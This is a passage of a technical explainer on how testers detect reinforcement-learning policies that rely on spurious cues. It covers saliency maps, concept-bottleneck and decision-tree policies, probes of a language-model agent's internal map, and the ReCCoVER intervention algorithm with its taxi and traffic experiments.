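Brown and Young scored the predictions by their error, with zero meaning a perfect match. Random guessing scored 0.368, and their method scored 0.151, or 0.153 on held-out training histories. The method identified the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, excluding near-ties, but they measured this on the same agents they used to fit the method. The figure fell to 79.03% when they also excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

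A version that used only the last training stage had an error of 0.204, which supports looking at the whole history. The order of the stages mattered less, since a version that left it out had an error of 0.153 on the data used for fitting. A version fitted only on agents with one training stage predicted those with two stages with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing.

These results come from one kind of maze, one network design and one training run per agent. The method also needs a large set of trained agents for its estimates, and few teams could train that many large policies. The method could help rank suspected correlations when training takes little compute, but a tester would still have to check the policy itself.

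### Drawing up the list

For each feature, a tester can ask what varied in training, what moved with it, and whether deployment can separate them.

The features should be things that can change separately, such as a coin or a wall, not individual pixels. De Haan and colleagues tried to identify which inputs mattered in MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill. Their method found better policies when each input described one thing than when they mixed the inputs together, with rewards of −137 versus −145 in one version and −140 versus −165 in another.

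The tester can use training records to find much of what varied during training. A feature that never changed has no measurable correlation with anything, so the tester should list such constants separately from the table of correlations. These include fixed starting points, goal locations and proportions of objects.

To find correlated features, the tester can count how often two features departed from their usual pairing. The features should include previous actions, elapsed time and the agent's position. The tester should count early and late training separately, because a correlation that the policy created will be much stronger in late episodes. Features that share a cause will appear correlated even if nobody knows what the cause is.

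Answering the question about deployment requires someone who knows where the policy will be used. If nothing there could plausibly separate two correlated features, relying on the wrong one will do no harm, and testers can drop the pair. They can rank the remaining pairs by how likely the features are to separate and how bad the resulting mistake would be.

Suppose, for example, that the parcel cart's four bays never moved in training, that the cart settled on one route to each bay, and that it worked with every kind of parcel in both daylight and lamplight.

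| Feature | What varied in training | What moved with it | What could separate them in deployment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker colour | Four colours | The printed code, always | A new sticker supplier | Test first |
| Location of each bay | Nothing | The bay's sign stayed in the same place | A new warehouse layout | Test if a move is planned |
| Cart's position on its route | Many positions | The parcel's code, once the routes were settled | A blocked aisle that forces a detour | Test |
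| Lighting | Daylight and lamps | Nothing | No correlation to separate | Leave out |

The task requires the cart to use the printed code, so the code is not a candidate for testing. The sticker is the first candidate because its colour matched the code on every training parcel, a change of supplier is likely, and a wrong delivery could be costly. The cart's position is easier to overlook because nobody designed that correlation and it may be absent from early training records.

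Each entry should also specify when the cue might affect the policy. The sticker matters when the cart chooses a bay, while the cart's position matters after it has set off, when it might no longer be tracking the code. A test that changes the sticker halfway along the route could therefore fail to detect that the cart used the colour at the start.

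## Inspecting what the policy uses

A list of suspected cues drawn from training records describes what a policy could have learned. A tester can narrow down the list by examining the trained policy, without needing an altered copy of the task. They can measure which parts of the input affect the policy's output, read its rules if it has readable ones, or look inside its network for information about the cues.

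### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the agent's observation. It is brightest where the input has most influence on the agent's output. Let $z_a(x)$ be the score that a policy network gives to action $a$ when it receives image $x$. A gradient map, also known as a Jacobian map, measures how steeply the score changes with each pixel $x_i$. A perturbation map blurs a small region $i$ to produce a new image $x^{(i)}$, runs the network again and measures how far the score moves:

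$$G_i = \left|\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x_i}\right| \qquad\qquad P_i = \left|z_a(x) - z_a(x^{(i)})\right|$$

A third kind, the object map, covers a whole object with the background colour instead of blurring a region.

Either measure can mislead a tester looking for spurious reliance. Suppose a parcel cart gives each bay 5 points if the printed code matches it and 1 point if the sticker does, then goes to the bay with the most points. If a parcel's code and sticker both match bay A, that bay gets 6 points. Blurring the sticker lowers this to 5, so the sticker shows up on the map, even though the cart always goes to the bay that matches the code.

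Now suppose another cart gives a bay 5 points if the code or the sticker matches, with nothing extra for both. When both match, blurring either one changes nothing, because the other still matches. The sticker is therefore dark on the map, but if a parcel has a red sticker and code B, the cart gives bays A and B 5 points each and may go to the wrong one. Errors like this are a particular risk with spurious correlations, because the cue and the feature that matters agree in nearly every training image.

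Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that blurring or masking pixels also creates images the game would never display, and the network's output on them may not mean much. They therefore tested explanations based on saliency maps by changing the game's state, using a version of Atari games that lets researchers set the state and then draws the screen as usual.

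Atrey and colleagues examined 11 papers that used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Saliency maps are often bright around a "tunnel" through the bricks, which has led to the popular claim that the agent has learned to aim there. If so, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. When researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became dimmer for shifts in one direction and brighter for shifts in the other, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The bright patch was therefore poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels. The agent may still aim at some of them, since the experiment measured saliency, not where the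 agent sent the ball.

In Amidar, where the agent has to cover a set of passages while avoiding enemies, the displayed score was often as bright as the agent's own marker. The researchers tried resetting the displayed score to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, holding it fixed, and counting it down from 3,000. Each change altered the reward over time, usually because the agent died early. The agent was therefore relying on the displayed score, which has no bearing on how to play.

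The saliency map identified a real cue but didn't show how much the cue mattered. The score stayed about as bright on the map under all four alterations, although they harmed the agent to different degrees. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one value was statistically significant.

The last claim was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies, since they seemed brighter than distant ones. Over 1,000 frames, the link between brightness and distance was statistically significant for only two of the five enemies, and it ran in opposite directions for those two. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away, distance had no significant effect for any of them.

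Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it on their own. If a map highlights the score display, that is a good reason to alter the score and measure the return, as they did.

### Adding up saliency by object

It is easy to find an explanation that fits a few striking frames. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, averages the result over a fixed set of 50 images, and repeats the calculation throughout training. Because the images stay the same, any change in the averages must come from the network.

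Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the network's output and works backwards. At each layer, it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. The total for object $o$ is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\sum_{p \in o} R^{(k)}_p(x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of images, and $S$ contains the neurons in the last hidden layer that account for at least 90% of the relevance. $R_k(x)$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ to the output, and $R^{(k)}_p(x)$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ to that neuron. For example, suppose two neurons have relevance 0.6 and 0.4, and the ball's pixels supply half of the first neuron's relevance and a quarter of the second's. The ball's total for that image is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4.

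The researchers applied this to Breakout agents trained with four algorithms. By the end, bricks made up about 60% of the total for agents trained with DQN or its variant QR-DQN, compared with about 20% for PPO and A2C, which both learn from recent experience. QR-DQN, PPO and A2C all reached scores of around 400, so comparing their scores would not have revealed the difference.

They then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while PPO and A2C agents were largely unaffected. Recolouring the score display and the wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any agent. This is much better evidence than a saliency map alone, because the saliency totals matched both which agents failed and which colour change made them fail.

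Beylier and colleagues trace the difference partly to the stored experience that DQN and QR-DQN learn from. In the T-shaped maze, a large store of experience stopped DQN agents from depending on their own habits. A training method that prevents a policy from relying on one cue may therefore encourage it to rely on another.

A second behavioural test used Pong with two balls. Some agents had trained with an extra ball that never earned a reward, but part of their saliency still fell on it. Twenty trained agents from each version of the game played 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. Agents mostly went for the ball with the higher saliency, but those trained with the unrewarded ball sometimes chose it. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change these preferences.

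The evidence from a third task is weaker. A simulated arm had to press coloured buttons, and its policy relied more on signals from the arm's joints and muscles than on vision. The researchers suspected that it had memorized where the buttons were. They trained new agents with buttons that moved, and saliency on the buttons was higher for these agents. This shows that training conditions affect what a policy uses, but moving the buttons for the original agents would have tested directly whether they had memorized the positions.

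This method also requires someone to decide in advance what counts as an object. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that totals for separate objects can hide relations between them, such as distances. This happens with an agent playing ordinary Pong.

### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary deep-network agents that scored 16.4 on average, compared with 14.6 for a human and −20.7 for random play. Saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that tracks the ball and tries to get it past its opponent.

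The researchers also built an agent whose decisions they could read. Its first stage turns the screen into a list of objects with properties such as position and size. A second stage uses fixed formulas to calculate relations between objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them. PPO then trains a small neural network to choose actions from these values, and another algorithm, VIPER, copies the network into a decision tree. This design is a concept bottleneck because the agent can choose actions only from quantities that people have defined and named.

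The tree showed that the Pong agent chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide to the ball's position. The researchers report that nobody had previously noticed this problem, although Pong is one of the best-known tasks in reinforcement learning.

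Delfosse and colleagues checked their reading of the tree using altered versions of Pong from HackAtari, a suite of modified Atari games. In one version, the opponent is invisible but still plays. Both the deep-network agents and the concept-bottleneck agents dropped to the level of random play, and deep-network agents trained with DQN showed similar drops. In another version, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, so its position no longer indicates the ball's position. Delfosse and colleagues cite both results as evidence against relying on saliency maps.

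The two versions are useful together. An agent might fail against an invisible opponent simply because it has never seen a screen with a missing paddle. The lazy-opponent version keeps everything on the screen and breaks only the correlation.

The saliency maps highlighted the opponent's paddle along with the ball, but a person looking at them could not tell whether the agent was trying to beat the opponent or copying its movements. The tree showed which relation the agent used, so the researchers could distinguish these explanations. The tree described only the concept-bottleneck agent, but it gave the researchers reason to suspect the same fault in the deep-network agents, and the hidden-opponent test then provided the evidence.

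The design also lets a user repair the policy. Delfosse and colleagues explain that a user could delete a single relation, the distance between the paddles. In their experiment, they instead removed the opponent from the agent's list of objects, which deleted every relation involving it. Deleting only the distance might not be enough if the agent can infer it from the paddles' positions.

The repaired agents could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent, so they serve as a reference policy showing that an agent can succeed without seeing the opponent. In ordinary Pong they scored 17.5, while the agents that relied on the opponent scored 17.2. Both scores had a spread of almost 2 points, so nobody could have used them to tell which agents had the problem.

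The method depends on a good list of objects. In these experiments, software read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory. When the researchers simulated a poorer detector, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, a version that kept the neural network instead of the tree still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. But no detector helps if nobody has defined the cue as an object, property or relation.

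### Policies trained as decision trees

A tree copied from a network may also behave differently from the original. A larger tree can copy the network more closely but is harder to read. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) avoids the copy by training the tree itself. Its method, SYMPOL, produces trees averaging about 50 nodes, compared with the 1,000 nodes the paper cites for VIPER.

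Each branching point in such a tree compares one feature $x_i$ with a threshold τ. Standard training adjusts a policy by following gradients, but this fails for a tree, because a small change in a threshold usually leaves every decision as it was. SYMPOL calculates each comparison as

$$\text{split} = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_i - \tau)}}\right)$$

With a threshold of 2, a feature value of 3 gives 0.73, which rounds to 1, and a value of 1 gives 0.27, which rounds to 0. The tree acts on the rounded value. When the training algorithm adjusts the threshold, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the smooth curve, which is about 0.2 at both points. PPO can then train the tree much as it would a neural network, and the tree that people inspect is the policy that acts.

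In a case study, Marton and colleagues show how a readable decision-tree policy can expose goal misgeneralization that might go unnoticed in a neural network. Their task, DistShift, is a small grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without stepping in lava. If the goal stays in one place during training, an agent can reach it by learning a route. A tester can read the tree's nodes to see whether any depend on the goal's position. If none do, the tree can't respond when the goal moves, however well it scored in training.

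*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) includes the same case study and also shows the trees produced by retraining with domain randomization, which varies the environment during training. A tester can compare the trees from before and after retraining to see whether the rules changed as well as the score.

A tree can be read this way only if its inputs mean something to a person. A tree that branched on the brightness of individual pixels would be as hard to interpret as a network. The method also has to be in place from the start, so it cannot help a tester who receives a finished neural network.

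### Probing a network's internal representations

A tester can record the activations of a large neural network, which are the numbers its neurons produce as it processes an input. The tester can then train a smaller model, called a probe, to predict something from the activations, such as the location of the goal. If the probe can predict that location in situations it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about it.

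Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model. They prompted it to navigate grids of up to 15 × 15 cells, given as text, without further training on the task. For each cell, a probe used the model's activations and the cell's coordinates to predict whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.

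A small neural-network probe classified up to 75.7% of cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on grids of the same size. It tended to mark several cells around the agent and the goal, but its top prediction for each was less than two steps from the true position on average. The model therefore held a rough map of the grid. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the probe's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%.

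Other probes were trained to predict the agent's moves. The best one predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations recorded after the reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. For predicting all of the first five moves, the best accuracy was 7.3%, from activations recorded before the reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

Probes can help distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one with an inaccurate internal map. The researchers checked moves that were mistakes in the real grid against the map they had decoded. On average, 57.9% of them would have been correct if that map had been accurate. An agent that walks away from the goal may therefore be heading for where its internal map places it.

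However, the clearest sign of a misleading cue came from watching the agent's behaviour. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it collected the useless key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. This resembles the behaviour of the agents that collected more keys than they needed for their chests. The map probe had no category for keys, so it could not have revealed this misleading cue.

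A successful probe also doesn't show that the policy uses the information. The colour-reading cart's camera sees the printed code, so its network may carry the code through several layers even if the code never affects which bay the cart chooses. Worse, a probe trained on ordinary parcels to read the code could succeed by detecting the colour, because the two always match. The tester would have to train the probe on parcels with shuffled stickers to avoid building the same spurious correlation into it.

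One way to check whether a policy uses certain information is activation patching, which means replacing some activations with those from a different input and seeing whether the action changes. Arghal and colleagues tried this with grids in which they had moved the agent or the goal. Patching a single layer at the positions where their probes had found information had no effect. The agent's choices changed only when they patched all layers at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the action. They leave the causal role of the decoded maps open.

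A more basic objection is that there may be no definite goal to find. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a model's internal states. Both approaches require a list of possible goals, each specified precisely enough to test for. But wanting to win a tennis match differs from wanting to win it within a certain time, and one can keep adding such conditions. Anyone designing a probe for an agent's goal must decide how finely to distinguish goals, and the result depends on that decision.

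The objection is strong against a claim such as "this network wants the coin", because a probe trained on levels where the coin is always at the far end has no examples that separate wanting the coin from wanting to reach the end. The objection is weaker against the claims a tester needs for a release decision. For example, the tester can check whether the agent turns left when the coin is moved to the left without settling what the agent wants.

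### Choosing a method and following it up

The choice of method depends largely on the tester's access. A tester who can only send inputs to a language-model agent and read its replies can't compute gradients or record activations, but can still delete parts of the input and see how the replies change.

| Method | Access needed | Cues it can suggest | Test to run next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation map | The policy's output scores for edited inputs | Visible regions or objects, such as a score display | Change the object in the task and measure return |
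| Gradient map | The network's weights | The same | The same |
| Saliency totals over training | Weights saved during training, and labelled objects | Objects that take a large or growing share | Recolour or move the object |
| Concept bottleneck or tree | Control over how the policy is trained, and meaningful inputs | Relations between objects, and features missing from the rules | Break the relation, as with the lazy opponent |
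| Probe | Internal activations and labelled examples | Information that the tester thought to look for | Change the input or the activations and watch the action |

An intervention is least necessary when the policy is itself a small decision tree. The tester can trace what it would do with a red sticker and code B, and formal methods can check many such combinations at once. But the tree doesn't include the effects of actions in the warehouse, so the tester still needs a model of the task, or a run of it, to find out whether a different action lowers return or causes harm.

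The other methods leave even the policy's action uncertain, so a tester has to change the suspected feature and see what the policy does. This applies to features that look harmless too. The second parcel cart's sticker was dark on the map, so a dark area is not enough reason to drop a feature that the policy is likely to use and that could do serious harm.

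## Intervening on one feature at a time

A tester can change one feature of a situation, leave the rest alone, and see whether the policy still does well. ReCCoVER, an algorithm that Gajcin and Dusparic published in 2022, does this for a finished policy before deployment. It picks out important states, alters one feature at a time in each, and runs the policy from there. It also runs reference policies trained with some features hidden, and reports causal confusion if one of them does much better than the policy under test.

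The tester needs the policy, a list of its features, and a copy of the task that can start from any chosen state. ReCCoVER also uses the policy's value function $V_\pi$, the expected return from each state.

### Choosing the states

Testing every state would be expensive, and a mistake matters more in some states than in others. Gajcin and Dusparic therefore test only critical states, which they define as local maxima of the value function:

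$$S_c = \{\, s : V_\pi(s) > V_\pi(s') \text{ for every } s' \in T_s \,\}$$

Here $T_s$ contains the states that the agent can reach from $s$ with one action.

These states tend to come just before a reward. Suppose a taxi earns 20 points for dropping a passenger at the right place and loses 1 point for any other step. Points earned one step later count for 1% less. At the destination, with the passenger aboard, the value is 20. One step away it is −1 + 0.99 × 20 = 18.8, and after the drop-off it is 0 because the episode is over. The state at the destination is therefore critical, but the state one step away is not, because the taxi can move from it to a better one.

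Taken literally, the definition excludes any state that some action leaves unchanged, because no value is greater than itself. For example, a taxi that drives into a wall stays where it is. A program therefore has to skip such actions.

A more serious problem is that ReCCoVER tests local maxima in state value, where the agent has a good opportunity, and the dangerous states may be elsewhere. Gajcin and Dusparic justify focusing on critical states with the example of a self-driving car close to a collision. But if the car can brake and reach a safer state with a higher value, the near-collision is not a local maximum, so ReCCoVER would not test it.

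Other definitions depend on how much the choice of action matters. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes one that compares the Q-value of the best action with the average over all actions. If braking has a Q-value of 5 and driving on has a Q-value of −15, the average is −5 and the gap is 10, so the near-collision would count as critical at any threshold below 10. The paper also notes that not every state with a large gap is dangerous, and proposes learning from people which states are critical. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead measures the reward the agent can expect to lose if it takes random actions for a few steps. In Pong, this loss is small when the ball is far away and large when the ball is about to reach the paddle.

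Definitions that use the policy's own value estimates have the same weakness as the SMARLA monitor, because a confused policy's estimates may be wrong. Measuring the reward actually lost avoids this problem but takes many more runs.

### Training policies on part of the information

The tester also needs to know how a policy would behave if it had never seen a particular feature. Training a separate network for every set of visible features would be slow, so Gajcin and Dusparic train one network for all of them. They adapted the design from de Haan and colleagues, who used it for policies that copy an expert. A list $G$ of ones and zeros records which features are visible, and the network receives

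$$[\,s \odot G\,;\; G\,]$$

The symbol ⊙ means that the program multiplies each feature by its entry in $G$, which sets hidden features to zero. The program then appends $G$.

Suppose the parcel cart has two features, with code B stored as 2 and a red sticker stored as 1. To hide the colour, the program sets $G$ = [1, 0], and the network receives [2, 0, 1, 0]. Without the second half of this list, a hidden colour would give the network the same input as a colour stored as 0.

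At the start of each training episode, the program draws a random $G$ and keeps it until the episode ends. It stores each experience together with its $G$ and updates the network only on experiences with the same $G$. The network therefore learns a different policy for each set of visible features. De Haan and colleagues trained their network to match recorded actions, whereas Gajcin and Dusparic used DQN, so their policies learn from reward.

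*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a simpler form of masking as a remedy. Its algorithm, CausalPPO, gives the policy only the features that matter for the task, so it can't learn to use the others. A tester could use such a policy as a reference, but someone would first have to decide which features matter. A permanent mask also removes features that matter in only some states, such as arm pain in the medical example. ReCCoVER can compare several masks and recommend different ones for different states.

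### Creating unfamiliar states

For each critical state, ReCCoVER sets one feature to a new value and starts an alternative environment from the altered state. The intervention changes the task as well as what the agent sees. For example, if the tester changes a taxi passenger's destination, the taxi has to go to the new destination to earn the reward.

When one of two correlated features causes the other, setting the effect breaks their correlation. The tester doesn't need to know which feature is the effect, because the program sets each feature in turn.

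With $N$ features that can each take $M$ values, one critical state has up to $N \times M$ alternative environments. ReCCoVER keeps only those whose starting state is unusual for the policy. It records a set of ordinary runs, counts how often each state occurs, written $n(s)$, and calculates a novelty score:

$$\mathcal{N}(s) = \begin{cases} 1/\sqrt{n(s)} & \text{if } n(s) \ge 1 \\ 1 & \text{if the state never occurs} \end{cases}$$

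It keeps an altered state if the score is above a threshold α, which Gajcin and Dusparic set to 0.9. A state that occurs once scores 1 and a state that occurs twice scores 0.71, so this threshold keeps exactly the states that occur at most once.

In the warehouse, a record of 100 parcels would contain each of the four matching pairs of code and colour about 25 times, so each pair would score about 0.2. Mismatched pairs would score 1. If a parcel has code A and a red sticker, the tester can change the code to one of three other letters or the sticker to one of three other colours, and all six altered parcels would pass the filter.

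Because the counts come from the trained policy's own runs, the filter can also pick out states that are rare only because of how the policy acts, such as those on the unused routes in the T-shaped maze. But it can't distinguish rare states from impossible ones. In a driving task, for example, putting another vehicle on the agent's own square would produce an impossible state that scores 1.

### Telling confusion from an impossible task

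ReCCoVER runs the tested policy π for $k$ steps in each alternative environment $A$, then does the same with the reference policies. It flags causal confusion if, for some set of visible features $G'$,

$$\mathcal{R}^k(A, \pi) \ll \mathcal{R}^k(A, \pi_{G'})$$

where $\mathcal{R}^k$ is the return over $k$ steps and $\pi_{G'}$ is the reference policy that sees only the features in $G'$.

The comparison is necessary because an intervention can make the task harder or impossible. Suppose the tester puts a blue sticker on a parcel with code A. The colour-reading cart goes to bay B, while a reference cart without access to colours goes to bay A. The reference cart's success shows that a policy could make the delivery without using colour. If the tester instead blocks the only route to bay A, both carts fail, so ReCCoVER reports nothing.

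A reference policy's failure is much weaker evidence than its success, because the task may be impossible, or the reference policy may be badly trained, lack a feature it needs, or rely on the same cue as the policy being tested. Gajcin and Dusparic assume that a policy doesn't rely on spurious correlations if it does at least as well as the references in every alternative environment. That conclusion depends on the quality of the references, so a tester should also record how often at least one of them succeeded.

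When a complete model of the task is available, a program can work out whether success was possible. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, call a state safe if some policy can avoid failure from there, and count an action as a fault only if it leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. As with the reference policy, a failure that the tested policy could not have avoided does not count against it. Their new algorithm decides whether a state is safe in time polynomial in the number of states, while the earlier TarjanSafe algorithm can take exponential time.

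Gajcin and Dusparic let the tester decide how large the difference in return must be. This decision is easy in the tasks they assume, where failure brings a large penalty. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) gives an example with a similarly clear gap, in which successes score between 75 and 100 and failures between −1 and 0. Two successes there differ by at most 25, while a success and a failure differ by at least 75, so any threshold between 25 and 75 would separate the cases. A task with gradual rewards, such as travelling as far as possible, has no such gap, so the tester would need repeated runs to distinguish a real difference from chance.

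A flag also doesn't prove that the hidden feature caused the failure, because the reference policy may be better trained. One way to check is to run the reference network with every feature visible. If it still succeeds, the tested policy still has a problem in that state, but hiding a feature may not fix it.

### The taxi experiment

Gajcin and Dusparic tried ReCCoVER on a taxi that has to pick up a passenger in a 5 × 5 grid and take them to a destination. The agent loses 1 point for each step, and gains 10 for the pick-up and 20 for completing the trip. It observes the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. The researchers added a fifth feature, a description of the passenger that strongly influences where the passenger wants to go. A policy that used the description to predict the destination would do well as long as the two stayed correlated.

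To make sure they had a confused policy to test, they replaced the destination with random values during training, which forced the policy to rely on the description. They then recorded 100 episodes containing 920 transitions. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states, in which the taxi was about to pick up or drop off the passenger, and created an average of 8.81 alternative environments for each, or 141 in total.

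Five features have 32 possible subsets, but the researchers trained reference policies on only four of them: all five features, all but the description, all but the destination, and all but those two. Each policy ran for three steps in every alternative environment.

ReCCoVER flagged four critical states, one for each possible destination, and in all of them the taxi had arrived with its passenger. When an intervention changed the destination, the confused policy did badly, and the reference policy that couldn't see the description did significantly better.

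All the flags came from changing the destination and none from changing the description, possibly because the description influences the destination in this task. If the passenger's destination changes along with the description, the two still match and the confused policy still goes to the right place.

The published rewards don't fully explain the difference in returns. They include no penalty for a drop-off at the wrong place, and without one, any policy that fails to complete the trip within three steps scores −3. A reference policy could then score higher than the confused one only if the new destination was very close. The environment presumably has a penalty that the published description leaves out.

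ReCCoVER flagged none of the pick-up states, where the destination doesn't affect the right action. The confused taxi would still have driven to the wrong place later, but a run of three steps from the pick-up is usually too short to show it. A small $k$ helps to locate the moment of a mistake, but the program then misses mistakes that take longer to affect the return.

The researchers then trained a new policy that saw the true destination after picking up the passenger, with the description replaced by random values. ReCCoVER again found 16 critical states, with an average of 8.43 alternative environments each, and flagged none of them. This repair restored the feature the researchers had removed, so the result provides little evidence about whether ReCCoVER can suggest a good repair for confusion that arises by itself.

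Besides seeing different features, the tested policy and the reference policies also differed in network size and in how many past experiences they stored. The tested policy's network had 256 hidden units and a store of 10,000 experiences. The reference network had 512 hidden units and a store of 320,000, shared among the four subsets. The size of the store can affect which habits DQN agents form, as in the T-shaped maze. The cause in the taxi experiment is hardly in doubt, because the researchers created the fault themselves, but a tester with an ordinary policy should train the references the same way as the original.

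### The traffic experiment

In the second task, the agent follows another vehicle through a traffic light to a goal. At each step it can move forward or stay where it is, with a penalty of 1 point. Running a red light or hitting the other vehicle carries a penalty of 10 points and ends the episode. The agent earns 10 points for crossing the light correctly and another 10 for reaching the goal. It sees its own location, the goal's location, the location and colour of the light, and the location and current action of the other vehicle.

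The other vehicle obeys the light, so an agent can get through by copying it. Gajcin and Dusparic produced a policy that copied the other vehicle by making the light's colour random during training. ReCCoVER found two critical states, one at the light and one a step away from the goal, and created 14 alternative environments for each. This time there were three reference policies: one that saw all the features, one that didn't see the light's colour, and one that didn't see the other vehicle's action.

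The program flagged the state at the light. When the light was red but the other vehicle drove on, the confused policy followed it and took the penalty. The reference policy, which couldn't observe the other vehicle's action, stopped. Each run lasted one step, which was enough here because waiting loses 1 point and running the light loses 10.

That reference policy could not safely drive the whole route, because an agent needs to know what the vehicle in front is doing to avoid hitting it. So a reference policy can be useful even if it is competent only in the state under test, as long as the run is short.

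The table lists the results for both tasks.

| Policy | Critical states | Alternative environments per critical state | States flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, confused | 16 | 8.81 | 4 |
| Taxi, retrained | 16 | 8.43 | 0 |
| Traffic, confused | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| Traffic, retrained | 1 | 15 | 0 |

The result for the retrained traffic policy is hard to interpret. At a red light, this policy saw the colour but received random values for the other vehicle's action. Everywhere else, it saw the vehicle's action and a random colour. But the researchers also trained it with a vehicle that sometimes ran red lights, so that it would encounter all the necessary situations. This change alone might have been enough to produce the result. In CoinRun, moving a small share of the coins had a large effect without hiding any features. The paper doesn't report a policy trained with the rule-breaking vehicle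 and all six features visible, which would show whether the choice of features made any difference.

ReCCoVER found only one critical state for the retrained policy, and the paper doesn't identify it. If it was the state near the goal, the check didn't cover the red light.

### How far the results can be trusted

The researchers put one fault in each of the two confused policies, and ReCCoVER found both faults in the states where the researchers expected them. This is a reasonable first test of the algorithm, but it can't usefully estimate how often the algorithm misses confusion or raises a false alarm. The four flags in the taxi task all come from one policy with one fault, so the experiments contain two detections in two attempts. A method that caught only 22% of confused policies would still catch both about one time in 20 (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

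A more informative experiment would train many policies with access to every feature. Probably only some of them would rely on the description or the other vehicle. The researchers could identify these by running each policy at length with the correlation broken, then compare the results with ReCCoVER's flags.

The deliberate faults were also about as strong as possible. A policy that received a random destination throughout training gains nothing from using it. An ordinary policy might use both features and follow the description only when the two disagree in certain parts of the grid. Since ReCCoVER checks only critical states, it could miss a policy that took a wrong turn halfway to the destination.

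Gajcin and Dusparic call their work exploratory and acknowledge that several steps are manual. They checked the critical states by hand and examined the flagged environments themselves to work out where the policy should use different features. This is manageable with four flagged states in a small grid, but they say the method must be more automated and scale better before it can be used beyond benchmark tasks.

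### The cost of trying everything

The taxi test took only 2,115 steps, with the tested policy and four reference policies each running for three steps in 141 environments. But a complete search is impractical because every additional feature doubles the number of possible reference policies. The table assumes that each feature can take ten values.

| Features | Subsets of features | Environments with one feature changed | Environments with two features changed |
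|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 4,500 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 200 | 19,000 |

The environment counts are for a single critical state and are upper limits, since some of the "new" values will match the features' existing ones. With 20 features and 16 critical states, testing every reference policy for three steps in every one-feature environment would take about 10 billion steps. Training would take even more steps. If each subset needed 1,000 episodes, training would take about a billion episodes in total. A shared network may need fewer, because experience with one subset can help it with similar ones, but Gajcin and Dusparic never trained it on more than four.

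Explaining decisions with Shapley values involves the same growth. A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution across all possible subsets of features, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the computation required is proportional to $2^n$ for $n$ features. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) describes the common workaround of estimating the average from a random sample.

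Random sampling could work for reference policies too, if the task depends on only a few features. Suppose a successful reference policy must receive five particular features and must not receive one cue, and the other 14 features make no difference. A random subset meets these six conditions with probability 1/2⁶ = 1/64, so about 190 random subsets would have a 95% chance of including a suitable one. With 12 necessary features instead of five, the tester would need about 24,500 subsets.

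De Haan and colleagues used a different shortcut to search for the right features. Their program gives each feature a weight, picks a subset that favours features with high weights, and runs the corresponding policy for an episode. It then updates the weights by linear regression on the returns so far, and repeats. For 20 features, it has to estimate 20 weights and a constant instead of a separate score for each of about a million subsets. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has a state of 14 numbers and therefore 16,384 subsets. Their method approached the performance of a policy without the misleading feature after tens of episodes.

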